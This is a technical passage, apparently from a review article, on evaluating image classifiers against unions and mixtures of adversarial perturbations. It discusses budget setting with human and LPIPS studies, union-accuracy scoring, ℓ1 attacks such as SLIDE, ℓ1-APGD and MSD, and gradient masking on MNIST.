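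Taking the sign of x0 limits the damage from ℓ1 noise, because moving x0 further below zero has no further effect. Tramèr and Boneh calculate that the classifier is right at least 65% of the time against the union. They assume an ℓ1 attacker who uses 2 units of budget on x0, when just over 1 is enough to reverse its sign. With the better attack, accuracy in this example is about 64%, which does not change the conclusion.

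The interpolated attacker uses a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x0 to 0, and two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift every weak feature by 0.1, so that each one's mean is also 0. The altered inputs then have the same distribution for both labels, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. By Claim 3, a linear classifier that beat 50% against the union would also beat 50% against interpolation, so no linear classifier can beat 50% against the union.

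Neural networks can learn similar limits. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained on images of handwritten digits with ℓ∞ noise had learned to ignore changes to a pixel below a certain threshold. Robustness to a union of norms therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to their mixtures, and only an attack on the actual network can measure the difference.

### The interpolated-attack experiment

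Tramèr and Boneh tested three networks, each trained on the more damaging of two perturbation types for every image. One classified MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the other two classified CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 budget was 2000/255, and the spatial limits were 30° and 3 pixels.

For noise with rotation, the attack split the budget between the two, tried random rotations and shifts, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each transformed image and kept the most damaging result. For ℓ∞ noise with ℓ1 noise, it updated two perturbations in turn. The researchers left out the two-norm test on MNIST because gradient masking made those networks look more robust than they were. The accuracies are for 1,000 test images.

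| Images and perturbation types | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against interpolation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

The two differences for rotation are probably underestimates, because the union attack tried every rotation and shift on a grid, whereas the mixed attack only sampled them at random. The mixed attack still did better. On MNIST, it broke the equivalent of a quarter of the images that had withstood each type alone.

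### Whether 3.1 points means anything

Tramèr and Boneh conclude that combinations of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise are "no stronger than their union". They say this is expected from Claim 3, because neural networks are close to linear near the data. But the interpolated attack reduced the number of correctly classified images by 31, about 5% of those that had withstood the union.

The net difference of 31 images is unlikely to be due to chance. With two separate samples of 1,000 images, a difference of up to about 4.3 points would be within the usual 95% margin. But if both attacks ran on the same images, only the images on which they disagreed matter, and a net difference of 31 would be within the margin only if they disagreed on about 250. The mixture would then have broken about 140 images that the single types missed, and missed about 110 that they broke. The paper gives only totals, so this is possible,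 but a mixed attack that can set b to 0 or 1 should rarely miss an image that a single type can break.

Differences in how thoroughly the attacks searched are a more serious concern. The accuracy against the union is only as low as the single-type attacks could make it. Another search method may find failures inside the two balls that those attacks missed, and these would look like a gain from mixing. Tramèr and Boneh's detailed results give an idea of the size of this effect. On the same network, adding two more attacks to their own ℓ1 attack lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 62.5%, with no change in the permitted perturbations. On a network trained only on ℓ∞ noise, the extra attacks lowered ℓ1 accuracy from 19.4% to 16.4%.

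Even with recent attacks, a baseline measured with one set of attacks can still be too high, even for a single norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared new combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, a widely used set, on 30 defences. With 12,000 queries, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 20 defences under ℓ1 noise and on 13 under ℓ∞ noise.

A weak mixed attack would have the opposite effect and hide a real gain. One reason to expect some gain is that Claim 3 extends only to networks that are linear throughout both balls. A network may well be far from linear over changes as large as the ℓ1 budget allows.

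The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that mixing these two norms added much less than mixing noise with rotation, which is narrower than Tramèr and Boneh's conclusion. To find out whether mixing the norms added anything, a tester could take the images that only the mixed attack broke and attack them again with each norm alone, using at least as many steps and restarts as the mixed attack had. Images that withstand both single-norm attacks would be evidence of a real gain. If these attacks break most of the images, the original difference came from how well the attacks searched.

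### Tests with full budgets

Tests in which each type keeps its whole budget have found larger effects. Engstrom and colleagues tested shifts and rotations separately and together on an ordinary MNIST classifier. Its accuracy was 89.8% under the worst shift, 71.0% under the worst rotation and 26.0% under the worst combination. The classifier therefore misclassified 10.2% of images under shifts alone and 29.0% under rotations alone, so its accuracy against the union must have been at least 60.8%, even if no image was in both groups. The combination lowered accuracy by at least 34.8 points more than the union did.

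Engstrom and colleagues also added ℓ∞ noise to rotated and shifted images, and found that the losses of accuracy roughly added up. On its own, this is limited evidence for mixing. Suppose noise alone lowers accuracy by 20 points, rotation alone by 30, and a mixture of them by 50. An attacker who chooses either noise or rotation for each image could also lower accuracy by 50 points if the two defeat the model on different images. A test of mixing therefore needs union accuracy as its baseline, rather than accuracy against each type.

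Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, made that comparison on newer models. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network if its output differs between the clean and attacked image. The attacker could rotate and shift a CIFAR-10 image within the same limits as in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, then add ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). The table compares networks trained with the same TRADES settings but against different attacks.

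| Perturbations used in training | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against the full-budget mixture |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise only | 10.55% | 3.52% |
| The more damaging of noise and rotation | 49.86% | 14.25% |
| Mixtures only | 38.62% | 19.40% |
| Noise, rotation or a mixture, chosen at random | 49.17% | 35.33% |

The network trained on the union lost 35.6 points when the attacker could mix perturbations. On MNIST, the corresponding network fell from 91.25% to 44.52%. Even these figures may overstate the networks' robustness, because the attack picked the worst of 300 rotations and shifts before adding noise, and a different rotation and shift might have been worse after the noise was added.

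The 35.6 points are not directly comparable with Tramèr and Boneh's 9.7 for the same pair of types, because Rowe and colleagues gave each type its full budget, allowed about twice as much noise, and used a different training method. They argue that splitting the budget "unreasonably" limits the attacker, because people cannot tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with faint noise added. That is plausible for noise this faint, but they support it with a few sample images and did not test it on viewers.

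Rowe and colleagues also prove that, on synthetic data similar to that in Theorem 4, no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against a full-budget mixture of noise and rotation. This is weak evidence for an advantage from mixing, because Tramèr and Boneh had already shown that the choosing attacker can force an error rate close to 50% without mixing in nearly the same setting.

The two networks with about 49% union accuracy in the table differed by 21 points against the mixture. Union accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy against mixtures, and the gap between the two depends heavily on training. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar benefit from training on mixtures for a wider range of changes, including hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained this way withstood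 combinations of these changes much better than networks trained on ℓ∞ noise.

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) reports a clearer advantage for mixtures of norms than Tramèr and Boneh found. At each step, the attack chooses for each pixel which norm's perturbation to apply. The paper claims that, on ImageNet, this is stronger than any single-norm attack against defences trained on several norms. Whether this conflicts with Tramèr and Boneh's reading depends on the budgets. In the example with weights 3 and 1, an attacker who takes the first change from the ℓ1 perturbation (0.2, 0) and the second from the ℓ∞ perturbation (0.1, 0.1) gets (0.2, 0.1). This lowers the total by 0.7, while an interpolated attack can lower it by at most 0.6. Choosing pixel by pixel between two full-budget perturbations can therefore produce perturbations that interpolation does not allow, so the attack's success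 would not show that splitting one budget between norms helps.

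## Setting size limits for each perturbation and for the mixture

A mixed attack exposes an error in a model only if the altered input keeps its true label. Researchers usually calculate robust accuracy by comparing the model's answer for the altered input with the original label, which assumes that the label still applies. If an attacker turns a handwritten 3 into a clear 5, the test counts the correct answer, "5", as an error and the wrong answer, "3", as robust. Size limits are meant to rule out such cases, but limits that work for each perturbation type alone can fail for the mixture.

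### Labels can change within a norm limit

Even a single perturbation type with a conventional size limit can change the label people give an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits. For each of 100 test images, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits to line them up with the test image, picked the closest, and changed the test image towards it. The researchers also made some of the ℓ∞ alterations by hand. A panel of people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if more than 70% of the panel agreed on a new label.

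| Alteration | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, so at least a fifth of these digits could become a different digit within a standard threat model. The researchers also tested a model mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.4. Its answers matched people's on 60% of the digits altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by hand, so for many of these images the guarantee, though valid, ensured a wrong answer.

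Tramèr and colleagues searched specifically for perturbations that change the true label. An ordinary attack searches for model errors, so it will probably change the true label less often. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is also unusually large, almost ten times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10. But norms separate harmful from harmless changes just as poorly on photographs. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm leaves the bird recognisable. A norm limit that excludes the pineapple also excludes the noise.

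### Three ways to limit a mixture

Suppose a faint digit has strokes with a pixel value of 0.5 on a background of 0.2, and people can read it as long as the strokes are at least 0.1 lighter than the background. The attacker may first reduce the contrast by up to half and then add ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.1. The worst noise darkens the strokes by 0.1 and lightens the background by 0.1, which reduces the difference between them by 0.2.

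| Change | Difference between strokes and background |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Contrast halved | 0.15 |
| Full noise | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Half of each budget | 0.225 − 0.10 = 0.125 |
| Both budgets in full | 0.15 − 0.20, so the digit disappears |

Each limit is safe on its own, but combining the perturbations at their full limits destroys the digit. The attacker needs only 0.075 of the noise budget to erase it and can use the rest to draw a faint outline of another. No classifier could be expected to give the original answer, so nothing about the model could be learned from a loss of accuracy on this image.

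Splitting one budget between the types keeps this digit readable but does not guarantee readability in general. Tramèr and Boneh's non-linear classifier withstood two kinds of noise separately but not a mixture with a split budget. Human vision is also non-linear, so two changes that people overlook separately may mislead them when combined at half strength. Splitting can also be too strict, as Rowe and colleagues argued for faint noise on a rotated picture.

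The third option is to cap the total change in the finished image. In the example, a cap that keeps the strokes at least 0.1 lighter than the background allows the attacker to halve the contrast and then add noise of up to 0.025. This limits the change people see, but it requires a measure that matches their judgement of how much an image has changed.

The choice also affects what we can conclude from a successful attack. A mixture that gives each type its full budget can always at least match the best single type, so its success does not show that the types interact. The mixture also makes a larger total change, and a larger amount of one type might have done as much damage. Showing that the types interact requires comparing the mixture with single types at equal distortion.

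### How LPIPS compares two images

A perceptual distance is designed to measure how different two images look to people. Researchers often use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It runs both images through the same image classifier and compares the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute before the final output. Activations respond to patterns such as edges and textures, so they depend less than raw pixel values do on each pixel's exact position.

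Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a version that works as follows.

1. At each location in a layer, take the activations of all the layer's channels, each of which responds to a different pattern. Scale this list so that its ℓ2 norm is 1.
2. Divide the result by the square root of the number of locations in the layer, so that large layers do not dominate.
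3. Join the numbers from all layers into one long list for each image.
4. Subtract one list from the other. The ℓ2 norm of the difference is the LPIPS distance.

Suppose a layer has four locations and two channels, and a perturbation changes the activations at one location from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaling both vectors to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4, the square root of the number of locations, gives about 0.14, which is the LPIPS distance if no other activations in the network change.

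#### The study of what people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches human perception. They used seven attacks at three sizes each: ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, warping, recolouring, and two attacks of their own that may make any change within an LPIPS limit. Online participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for one second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. For identical pairs, only 4.1% of answers were "different".

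The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated strongly with its average LPIPS distance (0.94 when the features came from AlexNet, an early image classifier). Even LPIPS distances computed with an untrained network matched people's answers better than the ℓ2 norm did.

This is good evidence that LPIPS can put different perturbation types on a common scale, but it supports a cap on mixtures only indirectly. The correlation compares averages over many images, for at most 21 combinations of attack and size, so it can be high even if LPIPS is badly wrong about some images. The study did not combine any of the five conventional attacks with each other. Its closest examples of mixtures are the two attacks with an LPIPS limit, which can alter a picture in several ways at once. Participants also reported whether they noticed a change, not what the picture showed. A dog with a visible tint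 is still recognisable as a dog, so a limit based on these answers may be much too strict for an attacker who only has to keep the dog recognisable.

#### Whether a perceptual distance can be fooled

An attacker limited by a perceptual distance has a reason to look for images that are close to the original by that measure but look different to people. LPIPS can allow such images because its first step discards the overall strength of the activations at each location. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. If the network under attack also supplies the features for LPIPS, a single alteration may both fool the classifier and make the measured distance too small. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet to compute the distance when they evaluated other networks, which reduces this risk.

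Tramèr and colleagues prove more generally that building a distance aligned with the true labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest example. A threat model needs less, since its distance only has to work for altered copies of each test image, but the result is a good reason not to treat any distance as a substitute for labels.

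Recent attacks optimise perceptual measures directly. *DAASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025; called *DASH* in its 2026 version) included SSIM, an older similarity measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure, in the loss of its mixed attack. A high SSIM score is then weaker evidence that the images look like the originals than the same score for an attack that did not optimise SSIM. The images also scored better on LPIPS than those of an earlier perceptual attack, so the gain was not confined to SSIM, but both measures can fail to detect the same visible changes. A tester who uses one measure as the cap should check the results with another measure and then ask people to judge the images.

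### The distortion of combined attacks

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used LPIPS and SSIM to compare the distortion from mixtures with the distortion from their parts. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on mixtures of ℓ∞ noise and warping. The noise limit was 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, and warping could move each pixel by up to 1.6 pixels. In the table, higher LPIPS distances mean more distortion.

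| Noise limit | Warping limit | Accuracy | Average LPIPS distance × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 36.09% | 2.83 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 24.30% | 5.00 |
| 8 | 1.6 pixels | 9.74% | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.8 pixels | 28.20% | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 pixels | 22.81% | 2.63 |

The full-budget mixture lowered accuracy by far the most, but it also distorted images about 46% more than noise alone. With half of each budget, the mixture lowered accuracy less than warping alone, so comparing only accuracies would have shown no advantage in splitting the budget. However, the half-budget mixture's distortion was much lower.

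The last row is the clearest evidence that warping and noise interact. Adding a quarter of the warping budget to the full noise budget lowered accuracy by 13 points compared with noise alone, and slightly lowered the average distortion. Jordan and colleagues suggest this is because warping has most effect at edges, where neighbouring pixels differ, and little in flat areas such as a plain background, where noise can still change pixel values.

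In another test, they removed the size limits and searched for the least distorted image that fooled a network trained on noise. The attack succeeded every time, both with noise alone and with noise and warping together. Adding warping reduced the average LPIPS distance by about a third, from 0.231 to 0.158 on the paper's scale. The attack optimised LPIPS, so some of that gain could come from weaknesses in the measure, but distortion measured by SSIM fell by a similar proportion.

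These results show that mixing perturbations can cause more errors at a given measured distortion, at least on one small network. They do not show that people would see less distortion, because the researchers did not ask anyone to rate the images. A low average also does not cap distortion, because it describes only the images the attack produced, and the same limits may allow much more distorted ones.

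### Making budgets comparable across types

A split budget only makes sense if the full budgets are comparable. If a 30° rotation is obvious and the permitted noise is invisible, an attacker limited to half of each budget can make a visible rotation and almost no other change. There are four common ways to match the budgets.

The simplest way to set size limits is to use conventional radii, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ noise on CIFAR-10. This makes results comparable with earlier papers, but it does not put the perturbation types on a common scale, and some types have no firm convention. For example, Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, while Jordan and colleagues allowed up to 7.5°.

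Human ratings can give perturbation sizes a clear meaning. Laidlaw and colleagues used their study to set small, medium and large budgets for each attack, so that people noticed attacks of the same size about equally often. In other studies, people labelled the images instead. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 184 people looked at 1,707 altered MNIST digits. They labelled 90% correctly at distortions up to 14.29%, only slightly fewer than for unaltered digits, but 71% above that level. Such a drop is a natural place for a limit if the attacker has to preserve the label but not the appearance.

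A third method sets budgets so that each perturbation type is equally difficult for a model trained to withstand it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measure an attack's difficulty at a given size by the best accuracy that adversarial training against it achieves. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they chose sizes as follows.

1. The smallest size is the largest one at which the trained model still does about as well as an ordinary model on clean images, meaning within 3 points of 87%.
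2. The largest size is the smallest one at which the trained model's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people.
3. Between these limits, they double the size repeatedly and measure the trained models' accuracy at each step. They then keep the six sizes whose accuracies best match those for ℓ∞ noise.

Testing several sizes matters because results from a single small one can be misleading. One of their models, trained on ℓ2 noise, seemed to withstand slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger. The method's weakness is that the perturbations that cause errors in networks differ from those that confuse people. If adversarial training works unusually well against one type, that type gets a large budget even if the resulting images are badly distorted. The check for images that confuse people limits this problem, but human judgement then sets the budget.

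Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 under the same title, with three sizes per attack, and had people label images at the medium size. Four people chose a class for each image or marked it as too corrupted, and the majority answer was used. That answer was correct for 95.4% of clean images and for between 90.0% and 93.4% of images under seven of the eight main attacks. Under Glitch, which turns the picture grey and shifts its colours in horizontal bands, it was correct for 80.2%, and people judged 16% of the images corrupted or ambiguous. The medium size therefore did not keep images equally recognisable under every attack, and a mixture that includes Glitch can add less of a second perturbation before people can no longer label the images reliably.

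The fourth method gives every type the same maximum perceptual distance. It needs no new study for each type, but the faults of the distance measure carry over to the budgets. None of the four methods determines how much the types damage an image when combined, even if their individual budgets are matched perfectly.

### A procedure for setting the limits

The remaining step is to test the mixture itself on people. The following procedure is for images. Limits for malware need other tests, because perturbed malware has to keep working but does not have to look the same.

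1. Decide what must survive. If the attacker needs an input that nobody can tell from the original, ask people whether the two look the same. If only the content has to survive, ask them what the altered image shows. Set a pass mark in advance, for instance that people label altered images at most 3 points less accurately than the originals.
2. Set a limit for each type alone, by increasing its size until the images no longer pass.
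3. Make mixtures at the extremes, where every type uses its full budget. With rotation in either direction and contrast either raised or lowered, there are four extremes, and each needs noise at its full budget as well. Random noise rarely changes a label, so include noise that an attack has optimised against a model and, as Tramèr and colleagues did, noise that moves the image towards another class. If the order of the operations can vary, test more than one.
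4. Have several people label each image without seeing the original, and let them answer "unrecognisable". Mix in unaltered images for comparison. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), half of the 100 images that 40 people labelled were unaltered. Gilmer and colleagues point out that altered images can also fool people who have little time, so labellers should have as long as real viewers would.
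5. If the mixtures fail, shrink all the limits by the same factor and repeat the test with new images. Alternatively, keep the single limits and add a cap on the total change.

Suppose people label 96% of the original images correctly, and the pass mark is 93%. At the full limits, they label 94% correctly with noise alone and 95% with rotation alone, but only 78% with both. With both at three-quarters of their limits, the score is 88%, and at half it is 94%. The mixed threat model can then use half of each limit, or the tester can try sizes between a half and three-quarters. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish these results. For a score of 94%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 200 images and about 1.5 points with 1,000.

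#### How failure shows

When limits are too large, people label fewer examples correctly or answer "unrecognisable" more often. The problem is more serious if most people agree on a new label, because the attacker has then made a valid example of another class.

A sample can miss such images, so people should also label some of the perturbed images that the model later misclassifies. Suppose the model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 perturbed images, for a robust accuracy of 70%, and people no longer see the original class in 60 of the 300. Only the other 240 are genuine errors. The attack might still have caused errors on some of the 60 with smaller changes, so the corrected robust accuracy against this attack lies between 70% and 76%.

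A perturbation can also change an image's true label while the model keeps its original prediction, which counts as a success and raises robust accuracy. The MNIST model with the 87% guarantee looked excellent until people labelled the altered digits. High robust accuracy at a budget that changes labels is therefore a warning sign, and the tester should also have people label some of the images the model appears to get right, including images altered towards another class.

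## Attacking a union of norms and scoring the result

To test a model against a union of norms, a tester runs at least one strong attack per norm on every test image and counts the image as a failure if any attack succeeds. Each attack needs step sizes and directions suited to its norm. At least one attack should also work without gradients, because some models look robust only because their gradients are unreliable. Interpolated attacks can produce perturbations outside the union and need a separate search.

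### Scoring ten images

Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly. Attack A, which uses ℓ∞ noise, makes the model misclassify images 1 to 4. Attack B, which uses ℓ1 noise, makes it misclassify images 4 to 6.

| Measure | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 5 to 10 | 60% |
| Attack B alone | 1 to 3 and 7 to 10 | 70% |
| Average of the two | | 65% |
| Union | 7 to 10 | 40% |

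The union accuracy is below 60%, the lower of the two single accuracies, because images 5 and 6 withstand A but not B. It would equal 60% only if B broke no image that A had missed. From the totals of 60% and 70% alone, the union accuracy could be anywhere from 30%, if the attacks broke entirely different images, to 60%. The tester therefore has to record which images each attack breaks.

A network's accuracy against a union of norms can be much lower than its accuracy against any one of them. Maini and colleagues trained an MNIST network on whichever of three kinds of perturbation was most damaging to each image. Its accuracy was 51.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 52.6% under ℓ1 attacks and 61.9% under ℓ2 attacks, but 42.1% against the union of all three.

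Average accuracy is the model's expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the types at random for each image. Tramèr and Boneh consider it the clearest measure of the trade-off between types, but prefer union accuracy for security because an average can hide a complete failure. Their MNIST network trained on ℓ1 noise averaged 43.0% over three norms, but its union accuracy was 0.0% because ℓ∞ noise broke every image. The network trained on ℓ∞ noise had a lower average, 38.2%, but a higher union accuracy, 6.8%. Weak attacks also inflate an average, whereas adding an attack can never raise union accuracy. If a third attack in the example broke only image 1, the average would rise to 73.3% while union accuracy stayed at 40%.

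A tester who needs only the union accuracy can save time by running the second attack only on the images that survived the first. In the example, B would run on images 5 to 10 and break two of them, which gives the correct union accuracy of 40%. But the tester would not learn that the accuracy under B alone is 70%, and so could not report the accuracy under each attack or the average of the two.

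Reviewers can use the same arithmetic to check a results table, since accuracy against several attacks combined cannot exceed accuracy against any one of them. In one table by Maini and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network has 50.3% accuracy under one ℓ∞ attack but 50.7% under all the ℓ∞ attacks combined. This discrepancy is too small to matter, but a larger one would suggest that the attacks ran on different images or different versions of the model.

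### The best step for each norm

PGD repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and then projects the result back into the ball. For a small step, the rise in loss is roughly the sum of each input value's change times its gradient. The best step of a given length makes this sum largest, and it depends on which norm measures the length.

- In ℓ∞, changing one value does not use up the allowance for another, so the best step moves every value by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.
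- In ℓ2, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length.
- In ℓ1, a change costs the same wherever the attacker makes it, so the best step spends everything on the value with the largest gradient.

Suppose an image has four values, the gradient is (5, 3, −1, 1) and the step length is 0.06. The last row of the table shows a compromise that changes the two values with the largest gradients.

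| Step | Change to the four values | Predicted rise in loss | Rise per unit of ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.06, 0.06, −0.06, 0.06) | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | (0.05, 0.03, −0.01, 0.01) | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| ℓ1 | (0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| ℓ1, spread over two values | (0.03, 0.03, 0, 0) | 0.24 | 4.0 |

The ℓ∞ step raises the loss most because an ℓ∞ length of 0.06 allows a much larger total change. The last column is the relevant one for an attacker with an ℓ1 budget. In that column, the single-value step is best and the ℓ∞ step is half as efficient.

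The projection also depends on the norm. For ℓ∞, the attack cuts any entry over the limit back to it. For ℓ2, it shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor. For ℓ1, it reduces the size of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes sum to the budget.

### Faster attacks for ℓ1 noise

The single-value ℓ1 step uses the budget efficiently but is slow, because the attack must compute a new gradient for every value it changes. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so using an ℓ1 budget of 12 means changing at least 12 values, and usually more than 24. An attack with only a few dozen steps has little chance to correct a poor early choice. It can also get stuck if the value with the largest gradient has already reached 1, because it may try to raise that value again at every step.

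Tramèr and Boneh designed the Sparse ℓ1 Descent Attack (SLIDE) to solve both problems. It starts with no perturbation and repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the gradient and ignore any value that the step would push out of the valid range.
2. Select the values with the largest gradients, for instance the top 1%, which is about 31 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.
3. Move all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss. The amounts add up to a fixed step length.
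4. Project the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball.

On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than single-value steps did, provided it changed a suitable share of the values. Maini and colleagues use a variant that picks a random number of values to change, from 5 to 20 on CIFAR-10, and report that the randomness helped reduce gradient masking.

Croce and Hein found that changing 1% of values at each step worked best on average for CIFAR-10, but that the best share differed between networks. Their attack, ℓ1-APGD, therefore adjusts the share as it runs. It starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step, to explore widely. After every 4% of its steps, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and sets the next updates to change two-thirds as many. Its steps start as long as the ball's radius and get shorter once that count stops falling. If the count falls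 again, the attack returns to long steps, starting from the best perturbation it has found.

In its stronger version, the attack spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the permitted radius and the next 30% in one with twice the permitted radius, before moving to the permitted ball. This helps because the most damaging perturbations tend to lie on the edge of the permitted ball, which is easier to reach from a larger ball than directly.

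With 100 steps and a radius of 12, ℓ1-APGD reduced accuracy more than SLIDE did on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. A set of ℓ1 attacks built around ℓ1-APGD also lowered the ℓ1 accuracy of Maini and colleagues' main network from the published 53.0% to 46.5%. Union accuracy cannot exceed ℓ1 accuracy on the same images, so their published union accuracy of 47.0% was probably an overestimate, though the comparison is not exact because the clean accuracies in the two papers differ by one point.

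### Multi steepest descent

The attacks above search one ball at a time. Multi steepest descent (MSD), by Maini and colleagues, searches the whole union in one run. It starts with δ = 0 and repeats three steps, 50 times for CIFAR-10.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
2. For each norm p, take the best step for that norm, vₚ, and project onto that norm's ball: δₚ ← Pₚ(δ + vₚ). With three norms, this gives three candidates.
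3. Run the model on all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.

All three candidates start from the same δ, whichever norm produced it.

For example, suppose the ℓ1 radius is 0.5, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1 and the current perturbation is (0.4, 0, 0, 0). With a step of 0.05 and the same gradient as before, the ℓ1 candidate is (0.45, 0, 0, 0). The ℓ∞ step first gives (0.45, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05), and the projection cuts the first entry to 0.1. MSD keeps the ℓ1 candidate unless the ℓ∞ candidate has a higher loss right after this step, even if several more ℓ∞ steps would have led to a higher loss.

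MSD has an advantage over separate attacks because it can move a perturbation from one ball to another during the search. An ℓ2 step may lead to a point from which an ℓ1 step works well, and an attack confined to the ℓ1 ball might never reach that point. MSD also needs only one gradient per round, while three separate attacks need three. Maini and colleagues designed it for adversarial training, which it suits because it produces a single perturbation per image.

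Evaluation still requires a separate attack for each norm. MSD keeps the best candidate at each step, so it may settle on the wrong norm early. Its result also depends on the relative step lengths, which the researchers suggest adjusting during training if the network becomes biased towards one norm. A single MSD run also doesn't give the accuracy for each norm.

A network may also have learned to resist only the particular search used in training. In an extreme example, the CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained with an ℓ1 version of PGD kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack but only 8.4% under an attack that does not use gradients. Croce and Hein saw a mild version of this in a network they trained with ℓ1-APGD, whose accuracy was 60.3% under their own set of attacks and 59.7% under five others.

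Maini and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on the first 1,000 test images with 15 attacks (four for ℓ∞, eight for ℓ2 and three for ℓ1). They restarted most of the attacks ten times and counted an image as a failure if any run succeeded. Their MSD-trained MNIST network had 65.2% union accuracy in a test with fewer attacks and no restarts, but 58.4% in the full test.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

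All the attacks described so far, apart from the one that reduced accuracy to 8.4%, rely on gradients. If small changes to the input have almost no effect on the loss, the gradient does not show which larger changes would cause an error. The attack then fails even though damaging perturbations exist.

Tramèr and Boneh found this in an MNIST network they had trained on the most damaging of ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise for each image. Its accuracy was between 70.0% and 75.7% under each of five gradient attacks, but its union accuracy was 52.4% once they included gradient-free attacks. In their introduction, they attribute the figure of about 52% to the gradient-free attacks alone, but their detailed results show that it covers all the attacks. Some of the drop may therefore have come from different gradient attacks breaking different images.

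Comparing attacks within one norm separates the two effects. The table gives accuracy under ℓ2 noise for three of their networks. The gradient-free attack is the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final answers. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

| Network trained on | PGD (uses gradients) | Boundary attack (gradient-free) | All ℓ2 attacks |
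|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| The most damaging of three kinds | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

PGD was the stronger attack on the network trained on ℓ2 noise, as expected of an attack with more information. It was weaker on the other two networks, and it missed most of the failures on the one trained on ℓ∞ noise. If PGD were the only attack used, that network would seem the most robust of the three to ℓ2 noise, although it is by far the least robust.

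#### How the thresholds hide the gradient

The cause is visible in the first layer of the ℓ∞ network. All but three of its filters have very small weights. Each of those three takes a single pixel value x and computes either α · max(0, x − 0.3) or α · max(0, x − 0.7), where α is a positive constant. The first function is zero for any pixel below 0.3.

Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (black) or 1 (white). ℓ∞ noise with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where the first filter still gives zero. The thresholds therefore provide real protection against the noise the network trained on. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 can raise the same pixel to 0.8, where the filter gives 0.5α. But the filter's output stays at zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient through it is zero at a black pixel. PGD therefore gets no information from the gradient about which of several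 hundred black pixels are worth raising.

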